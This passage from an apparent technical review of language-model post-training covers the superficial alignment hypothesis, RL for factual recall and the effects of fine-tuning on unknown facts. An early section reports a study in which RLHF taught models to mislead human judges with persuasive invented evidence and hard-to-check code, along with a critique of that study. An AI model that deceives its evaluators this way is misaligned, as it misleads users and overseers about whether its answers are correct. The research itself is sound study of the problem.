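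AI judges can make the same mistake. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3 8B, one on 1,000 general chat examples and the other on 1,000 worked maths problems. They tested both on school maths questions and asked GPT-4o which answers were better.

| Training examples | Correct answers | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
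| General chat | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Maths problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge, GPT-4o, overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right a third as often, apparently because that model wrote like a chatbot. GPT-4o could have worked out most of these sums, so a judge may overlook errors it is able to find. Asking the judge to check correctness separately, or giving it the right answer, is a sensible precaution.

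### An experiment on misleading answers

Preference training may teach a model to hide its errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens, picking one of two options and arguing for it. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the story, had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

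The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers to questions like these, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies to their own prompts. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This stood in for human judgement, because people in a pilot study had typically relied on two or three simple tests.

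| Training | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed all the tests that the students tried, even though the students spent slightly longer on these programs and ran slightly more tests.

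The reading results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and reported serious faults. The reward models were not given the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. The policy was given only the opening of the story, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time.

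Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they used Llama 3.1 but kept the old cuts to the text, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the two reward models and did not repeat the study with human judges.

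The programming experiment had problems too. About a third of the prompts were cut short, and the limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. In a reply on the same page, Wen and colleagues argue that cutting text is common in popular training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

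The critique is persuasive about ordinary RLHF on tasks where the evidence fits in the prompt, because a careful developer would give the model any story it was asked about. For rare facts, however, the faulty set-up resembles real conditions. A model that has not learned the capital of Poni Province has no source to consult, and neither does a labeller who doesn't look it up. In the original experiment, training under these conditions made the arguments more persuasive but left accuracy at about the level of guessing. Preference training worked much better in the corrected experiment, where both the model and the labeller had the facts. It improved the model's use of a text it had been given, which is a change in conduct and reading skill.

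Giving the judge the correct answers also helps. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. Developers can approximate this by paying labellers to look things up or by giving an AI judge access to documents. Better checking makes the reward more accurate, but the policy must still produce a right answer before it can be rewarded for one.

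### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the 2023 LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. The model became a strong assistant without any preference training. To explain this, they proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people.

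LIMA is good evidence that a model's conduct can be trained with little data. It is weaker evidence about capabilities, because its tests were mostly open-ended chat in which judges compared answers. The maths comparison above, which used the LIMA dataset as its chat examples, shows how badly such a test can mislead.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the hypothesis with objective benchmarks. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100 to 10,000 examples of a task. Style and format errors largely stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. But reasoning errors kept falling, and accuracy on maths, programming and multi-step questions rose as a power of the number of examples.

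They also tried to teach Llama 3 8B new facts by fine-tuning it on statements about 100 news events from after the period its training covered. A version already trained on multi-step questions then answered 81% of direct questions about the events. The same questions were in the training data, so much of this may be memorisation, but the model also answered 55% of questions that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify.

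The result from Raghavendra and colleagues contradicts the claim that a model can learn facts only in pretraining. However, they studied only supervised fine-tuning, using text that stated each fact outright, and left RLHF for future work. Their result therefore does not show that preference comparisons can teach facts.

Chen and colleagues used their experiment with Llama 2's last layer to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They counted a change as superficial if the last layer alone could reproduce it. The last layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety. On average across two model sizes, it also reproduced 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

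In one of their examples, the models had to work out the total cost of some pastries. The original base model added three prices and ignored the quantities. With its new last layer, it set out the working like an assistant and calculated each subtotal correctly, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. Llama 2 Chat, with all its layers tuned, gave the correct total of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also improves reasoning and the use of context, and that changing only the last layer can't fully provide these gains.

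### A stricter version of the hypothesis

The two sides had been using different definitions. Zhou and colleagues never said exactly what they meant by knowledge, capabilities or format, and their critics had to choose a meaning to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition based on the length of computer programs. They measure how hard it is to adapt a model to a task by

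$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

where $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the score required and $\theta$ the model's parameters. $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is the program's length in bits, not counting the model or standard software libraries. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough to get a high score from a pretrained model.

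Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short ones that contained a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or a small set of added parameters. They tested three models on school maths, English-to-French translation, and following precise instructions.

The pretrained models scored at most 29.6% on the maths test. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. Reaching the best scores on instruction following took longer programs, of a little over 1.25 megabytes.

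This version of the hypothesis answers part of the criticism. Raghavendra and colleagues had taken the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score. Under the new definition, a model may need little information to reach a high score even if it needs a great deal to gain the last few points. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to count only changes to the last layer as superficial. When they changed only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B, they got long programs with low scores, so this method probably understates how easily a model can adapt.

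The new definition has a weakness too, because it doesn't specify how short a program must be to count as short, or how high a score must be to count as high. Critics and supporters can therefore agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether they show something superficial. The measured lengths are also only upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

None of the three tasks required rare facts, for which the result should be very different. The 545 bytes that made Olmo 3 32B fairly good at maths could work only because the model had already learned most of what it needed. The same number of bytes would hold about 500 birthdays. A program that let a model answer questions about birthdays it had never learned would have to contain those birthdays, and every additional thousand would add about 8,500 bits, however capable the model was.

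## Using reinforcement learning to bring out facts the model holds

Many of a model's wrong answers concern facts it has stored but fails to recall. Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards can correct some of these errors. Rewarding right answers to one set of questions also improves the model's answers to others, including questions about facts that never came up in the RL training.

### Training recall with a right-or-wrong reward

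Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its parameters alone. The models had to reply with a single name or phrase, without written reasoning. Each model generated five answers per question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared them with a reference answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

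A model could also improve by memorising the training answers. To rule this out, the researchers removed every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question, even in different words. On Natural Questions, this removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions.

They compared RL with three other methods, all using the same training questions:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate the reference answers.
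- Rejection fine-tuning sampled answers from the current model, fine-tuned it on one right answer per question, and repeated the cycle.
- DPO used the reference answer as the preferred one and the model's most frequent wrong answer as the rejected one.

The table gives the accuracy of each model's default answers on Natural Questions (NQ) and on SimpleQA, a much harder set.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, NQ | OLMo-2-7B, NQ | Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleQA | OLMo-2-7B, SimpleQA | Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA |
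|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| SFT | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| RL | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 3.9% |

RL raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 13 to 16 points, and no other method gained more than 7. PPO worked about as well as GRPO. The gains carried over to other question sets, except SimpleQA. A model with 72 billion parameters improved by 15 points.

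No method made a meaningful difference on SimpleQA. The models answered only about one question in 20 correctly to begin with, so there was rarely a right answer to reward during training.

Two details suggest that better recall may not explain all of the improvement. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, SFT achieved between 73% and 96% of RL's gain. The answers to some PopQA questions are occupations, religions or sports, so a model could improve a little just by learning which answers are common.

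The judge may also have inflated the gain. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after. People accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, a rise of 8 points. The judge accepted 45 and 59, a rise of 14. It never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 of the earlier answers and only 5 of the later ones, perhaps because the later answers were easier to mark. The samples are too small to show how much this affected the main results.

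### Evidence that the models already held the facts

The facts in the test questions did not appear in the training questions, so RL could not have supplied them directly. Yang and colleagues also looked at questions that a model had got wrong by default before training. The more often the right answer had appeared among 128 samples, the more likely RL was to make it the default:

| Right answers in 128 samples before RL | Share answered correctly by default after RL |
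|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The model's most probable answer to each of these questions was wrong, so making that answer more probable could not have produced these corrections. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers, which also favours the most probable answer, hardly improved accuracy. RL must therefore have strengthened whatever information in the model distinguishes the right answer from a more probable wrong one. This fits the results in *Inside-Out*, where probes of models' internal activations ranked answers better than the models' output probabilities did.

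The pass@k results support the same conclusion. After RL, one or two samples from a model included a correct answer about as often as 16 or 32 samples had before. The advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and at 256 samples the two versions solved nearly the same share of questions. RL had mostly reduced the number of attempts the model needed to find answers it could already produce.

The hardest questions were the most useful for training. Yang and colleagues grouped questions by how often the model had answered them correctly in 128 samples, then trained a separate model on each group, using the same number of questions for each.

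| Training questions | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Right in at least 65 samples | 31% |
| Right in 3–64 samples | 70% |
| Never right | 83% |
| Equal mix of "3–64" and "never right" | 100% |

Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the full training set, yet training on them alone recovered 83% of the gain. The shares of the gain recovered by each group of questions add up to more than 100% because training on each group teaches much of the same general skill.

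Easy questions contribute less because GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers, and it has nothing to learn from when all five are right. Hard questions can still produce an occasional success. The model wrote 40 answers to each training question over eight passes through the data. If each answer to a hard question had a 0.5% chance of being right, about 18% of such questions would get at least one right answer, even if the model did not improve. Recall does improve during training, which makes further successes more likely.

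### Training on facts the model has probably never seen

Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea by training a model on facts it probably lacked and then testing it on facts it probably held. They took questions from PopQA and counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared close together in Dolma, a large public collection of pretraining text. They kept only questions that Qwen3-8B had answered incorrectly three times.

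The 731 training questions were about pairs that never appeared together in Dolma, and the 208 test questions were about pairs that appeared together more than 100 times. The training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test questions asked about other kinds of fact, such as composers, parents and capitals, so learning who directed a film could not directly reveal who composed a song.

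Reinforcement learning (RL) raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same training questions raised it to only 0.96%. A larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 7.05% with RL and 0.64% with SFT. Both methods used the same facts, so exposure to them cannot explain the difference.

Dolma is not Qwen's own pretraining corpus, so some of the "unseen" facts may have been in Qwen's training data. The 10.1% gain amounts to only 21 of 208 questions, and the model still failed on the rest.

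Zhang and colleagues compared six training methods to find out which ingredient mattered:

| Method | Source of the answers used in training | Test questions right |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers | 0.96% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | The model's own right answers, sampled once | 2.40% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | The model's own right answers, resampled for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO | The model's own answers, sampled once | 3.37% |
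| GRPO | The model's own answers, resampled on each pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO | The model's own answers, resampled before every update | 10.1% |

Training on fresh answers from the current model made the biggest difference. With both GRPO and rejection fine-tuning, accuracy was at least three times as high when the model kept writing new answers as when it reused its first ones. GRPO also penalises wrong answers, unlike rejection fine-tuning, but this added almost nothing when the answers were fresh.

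Yang and colleagues found a much larger difference between RL and rejection fine-tuning, and they credit part of RL's advantage to learning from wrong answers. But their rejection fine-tuning collected new answers only once per training round, so it trained on older answers than RL did. The smaller study may also have missed a real difference, since its confidence interval is consistent with either method being ahead by about four points. Both studies support using fresh answers, but the value of penalising wrong ones is still uncertain.

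Copying another model's reasoning seems to be a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek had trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. It scored 37.5% on questions about medical codes, compared with 48.2% for a reasoning model built on the same base. In 32 of 40 wrong answers the researchers examined, the model copied phrases such as "wait" but never really abandoned its first guess. The two models' training differed in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

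### Recalling facts through reasoning

A model that reasons before answering can recall facts that it almost never produces when answering directly, even over many attempts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer, and the improvement often grew with the number of samples. It nearly doubled the share for Qwen3-32B on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that reasoning mainly helped recall.

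In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt listed only the first nine kings.

False facts in the reasoning can mislead the model. On the same version of SimpleQA, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions explain some of this gap, but it remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Using only reasoning with correct facts would have raised average accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. A developer could try rewarding true intermediate facts during training, though Gekhman and colleagues did not test this.

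RL can also train this kind of reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that RL with checkable rewards can improve this. Zhang and colleagues point out that the work does not separate the effect of better recall from the effect of exposure to facts during training.

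Reasoning takes compute every time someone uses the model. Training the model to recall facts directly takes more compute at the start but keeps answers short, which matters for a product that handles many simple factual questions.

### What the results imply for RLHF

These experiments rewarded answers for matching a reference, not for matching human preferences, so the results do not show that RLHF improves recall.

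DPO raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions only from 30.2% to 30.5%, even though each training pair contained a right answer and a wrong one, which is better factual information than labellers usually provide. In the example that Yang and colleagues show in detail, Qwen's accuracy barely rose even on the training questions. Fixed preference pairs are therefore a poor way to improve recall, and ordinary human comparisons would probably do no better.

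The result does not show that RLHF would fail with answers generated during training. The DPO pairs were fixed beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO also worked badly with old answers. Neither team tested online DPO or a reward model trained on human preferences. Such training might improve recall if the reward model usually scored true answers higher, which is least likely for rare facts.

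### Can longer RL add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL with checkable rewards only brings out abilities that a model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

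Training even seemed to narrow what a model could do. In one run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school maths problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of the problems, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success.

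*ProRL* (2025) disagrees, arguing that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling, according to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly which methods their pretraining text contained.

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules replace strings of letters with single letters. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining text contained only single steps. The test problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the model's limit of 256 tokens.

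During RL, the model learned to combine steps, for instance by replacing "bae" with "a" directly. Before RL, it solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. It again learned shortcuts that its starting version rarely produced. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that neither the demonstrations nor the RL problems had required. Although the shortcuts were new, the strict length limit makes the gains look larger, since the starting model might have solved many of the problems if it had room to write out every step.

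Other work found that the results of RL depend heavily on what the model learned beforehand. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a model two ways to solve arithmetic problems in which symbols stood for numbers. RL then taught it to choose the better method for each type of problem, and accuracy passed 95%. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at 50–60%. RL made the model better at chaining several problems together only if its earlier training had included two-part examples.

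Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly found that their model learned shortcuts reliably only if its pretraining text often had several reductions in a row. The two studies differ on how much RL can create, but in both, a model needed some earlier practice at joining steps.

Results on more realistic problems also vary with the training data:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills, and they usually failed when a problem needed both.
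- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems, and a 4-billion-parameter model's score on chains of three rose to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models could reuse parts of arithmetic solutions in new arrangements, though some arrangements stayed difficult.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 maths problems that a model solved by default only after RL. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. In a separate test, training for 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the marking ignored formatting errors.

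Yue and colleagues are probably right that RL mostly made existing solutions easier to produce in the fairly short training runs they studied. The later experiments are good evidence that RL isn't limited to this in general. A model can learn new methods through RL when it already has the parts of those methods, has some practice at combining them, and gets problems hard enough to require the combination.

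### Why trial and error works for skills but not for most facts

Reinforcement learning can build a skill in stages. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. But it will solve two-step problems a quarter of the time, so it can practise on those first. If practice raises its success at each step to 90%, it will solve the ten-step problem about 35% of the time.

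Most facts have no easier version for a model to practise on. Rewarding a lucky guess at someone's birthday may teach the model that date, but the next person's birthday will be just as hard to guess.

Teaching a missing fact with RL also requires a reward check that contains the fact. To grade a model's answer about a birthday, the developer must already have the correct date, and could simply add it to the training text or the prompt. By contrast, a program can grade a simplified circuit by checking the result, without containing the method that produced it. RL can therefore discover a method that nobody wrote down, but it is a wasteful way to teach a known date.

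### A procedure for training recall

1. Check that recall is the problem. Direct sampling, a structured prompt or reasoning should produce some of the right answers. If a better prompt or a reasoning model is accurate and cheap enough, use that instead of training.

2. Measure how much there is to gain. Take 128 answers to each of a few hundred test questions, and compare the accuracy of the default answers with the share of questions answered correctly at least once. A large gap is promising if the answers are hard to guess. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models that started at 17% or more improved, while those at about 5% did not. If a model starts near the lower figure, supplying documents is a better first choice.

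3. Choose the training questions. Yang and colleagues used 5,000 to 10,000 for the sets on which RL worked. Leave out those that the model already answers correctly more than half the time. Keep questions with occasional successes and those with none in 128 samples, and favour answers that are hard to guess. Public question sets can help because the gains carry over, but the test set should reflect what users actually ask.

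4. Keep the test facts separate. Search for training questions with similar meanings as well as identical wording. A second test on different kinds of fact, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, gives stronger evidence of better recall.

5. Reward meaning, not exact wording. When Yang and colleagues required an exact match, Llama reached only 32.1% on Natural Questions, compared with 46.4% when a language model judged the answers. Give the judge the reference answer, and require a single answer so that the model can't earn a reward by listing many names. People should check at least 100 of the judge's decisions before training and another 100 afterwards.

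6. Generate fresh answers throughout training. GRPO with five answers per question is a reasonable starting point. Yang and colleagues' RL experiments took about 80 hours in total on one machine with eight GPUs. A team that only has tools for supervised training can use rejection fine-tuning, but should resample answers as often as it can afford.

7. Stop when accuracy on the separate test facts levels off. Yang and colleagues ended rejection fine-tuning after five rounds without improvement, and the same rule could work for RL. Rising accuracy on the training questions alone may only mean that the model is memorising answers. It is also worth repeating the 128-sample test, because a fall in the share of questions answered at least once means that some facts have become harder to reach.

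## Adding facts the model lacks

Recall training can't help with a fact that the model never learned. If a company wants a model to know its products, or a hospital wants it to know its procedures, someone has to supply the facts. An easy way is to write them as questions and answers and add them to the fine-tuning examples. The model usually learns to answer those questions correctly, but it may also start making mistakes on other questions that it used to get right.

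### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues measured this effect in their 2024 study, using SliCK, a scheme they devised to sort facts by how reliably a model produces them. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on questions about 12 kinds of fact, varying the share of Unknown facts but not the size of the training set. The test questions were about other facts, so the training could not supply their answers. A fall in test accuracy therefore meant that the model had become worse at using facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

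The model learned the unknown facts late. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By 50 passes, it answered every training question correctly.

The researchers tested whether the unknown examples were harmful or merely useless by deleting them and training on the rest. This made almost no difference when training stopped at peak performance. After 50 passes, the model trained without the unknown examples did better, by a margin that grew with the share of examples deleted.

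They also trained on one category of fact at a time:

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5% | 41.8% |

After 50 passes on Unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Before fine-tuning, its default answers to these questions were correct with all ten prompts.

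The best training examples were MaybeKnown facts, which the model gets right with some prompts and not others. After training on HighlyKnown facts alone, the model answered 60.1% of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown facts. A team that only wants to teach a question-answering format should therefore use MaybeKnown facts.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results by fitting a straight line to the scores from every mixture after every pass:

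$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the whole training set. If half the examples are known and half are unknown, neither fraction can exceed 0.5.

Suppose training stops early, when the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones. The fractions are then 0.45 and 0.05, and the predicted accuracy is $36.9+3.3-0.4=39.8$. If training runs to the end, both fractions are 0.5 and the predicted accuracy is $36.9+3.65-4.15=36.4$, a loss of 3.4 points. The measured scores for this mixture were 43.0 and 38.8, a loss of 4.2 points. Both predictions are too low, but the predicted drop is roughly right.

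The damage extended to seven kinds of fact that the training set did not cover. A linear fit to those questions had slopes of 3.2 and −3.0, so learning the locations of places it did not know could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. The study used one model and short answers, but later work found the same pattern in other models.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Zucchet and colleagues saw a more abrupt version in their small model trained on made-up biographies. When they fine-tuned it on new people, it lost much of its stored information about the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. It lost more when they added more new people. Mixing the old biographies back into the training data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial fall.

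They traced the damage to the feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a lookup table from names to attributes. The model's attention patterns, which determine how it combines information from different tokens, hardly changed during fine-tuning. A tiny network with no attention forgot in much the same way.

This shows where the damage occurs but doesn't fully explain why. The model might be running out of capacity. It might also be learning to answer whether or not it knows, since every training example rewards an answer. Or new facts might interfere with old facts about similar things.

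Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested these explanations against each other by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell more than 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

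A lack of capacity or a habit of guessing should have caused similar harm in both cases. The researchers also made two in-between sets by replacing parts of the realistic names with random characters. With 10,000 facts in each set, the loss rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more realistic.

They explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. One training step on a new subject $j$, whose answer is $a$, changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

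$$\Delta s_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\;k_h\rangle$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the model's internal representations of the two subjects.
- $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the directions in the output layer that stand for the two answers, and $\bar u$ is the average direction under the model's current predictions.
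- The angle brackets give the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way.

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, by an amount that depends on how similarly the model represents Bergadena and Milan. A random identifier has a representation less like Milan's, so learning that it is in Greece does less harm. Kaplan and colleagues offer this as a qualitative account that predicts which facts training will damage more, but not by how much.

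Their experiment covered only one kind of fact, so a habit of guessing may still contribute with other kinds. But interference is the better-supported explanation. If it is correct, a list of random part numbers should be safer to train on than a list of new brand names that resemble existing ones.

### Limiting the damage

A team that doesn't need the new facts can stop training early or delete the unknown examples. It can also relabel them "I don't know", which the next section covers. Stopping early is harder to time well when the data covers many tasks, because performance on each may peak at a different point.

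Another option is to freeze part of the model. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could recall reliably and 8,000 it could not recall, then tested it on other facts it had recalled reliably before the fine-tuning. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned the task but almost none of the new facts, and it could still recall most of the old ones.

Where the new facts do matter, they recommend self-distillation. The model first trains for one pass on known facts only, to learn the question-and-answer format. The researchers save a copy of it at that point, then train on all the facts with the loss

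$$\text{total loss}=N+\lambda D$$

where $N$ is the ordinary next-token loss and $D$ measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the saved copy. They set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. The second term resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, except that it applies to the written training answers instead of answers sampled from the policy.

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still answered correctly |
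|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of standard | About 91% |
| Standard, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points from its peak, instead of about 15. Methods that constrain parameter changes directly, including LoRA, helped much less, leaving accuracy on those facts between 78% and 84%.

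The benefit carried over to ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with only the attention layers trained. An AI judge preferred the self-distilled model's answers about as often as the standard model's (52.3% and 50.5%), but preferred the attention-only model's less often (47.2%). Self-distillation looks like the better default unless preserving old facts matters more than answer quality.

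The figures for new facts come from the training questions themselves. A model that can answer "Where is Benedict located?" after training on that question may still be unable to use the fact in another context.

### How much RLHF data stays in the model

Preference data could also carry facts into a model. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the data from each RLHF stage the final model could reproduce. They worked mainly with Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, and several thousand synthetic Python programs.

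The researchers gave the model the start of a training example and let it continue with greedy decoding. They counted the example as memorized only if the model's continuation was within 10% of the original, measured by the edits needed to turn one into the other, and a control model's continuation was not. The control model had not trained on the example, so this comparison excluded code that any competent model would have written.

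| How training used the examples | Share memorized |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Under 0.5%, after 70 passes |
| Direct preference training, Gemma 2B | 18.2% |
| Direct preference training, Gemma 7B | 19.5% |

The reward model had fitted its data well, since it gave clearly different scores to the good and bad examples. Most of the text in that data did not reach the policy, because the policy receives only scores for its own answers. This agrees with the earlier estimate that rewards carry few bits. Tests with larger models, and with chat data instead of code, also found little memorization of reward-model data.

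The direct method was identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. It trains on the text of the preferred and rejected answers, which probably explains why it caused about as much memorization as supervised fine-tuning. DPO also trains on this text, but Pappu and colleagues did not test DPO. They also used different models for IPO and RLHF, so the comparison is not exact.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what a model had memorized in fine-tuning. The model could still reproduce 43–47% of 319 memorized examples afterwards. In a separate test, the researchers planted invented file paths containing people's names, and the fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of its completions. Reinforcement learning left this rate unchanged with a strong KL penalty and reduced it to 12.6% with a weak one.

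A model can learn a date without memorizing the sentence around it, so failing to reproduce a text does not show that the model learned none of its facts. Even so, reward-model data seems to be a poor way to teach a model facts. For the same reason, private text that the model should not repeat is safer in reward-model data than in fine-tuning data.

### Why a fact needs many wordings

Supervised fine-tuning puts text into a model, but a model can memorize a sentence and still fail to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 made-up people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people. They tested the models on questions about the other half, whom the models had seen only in the pretraining biographies.

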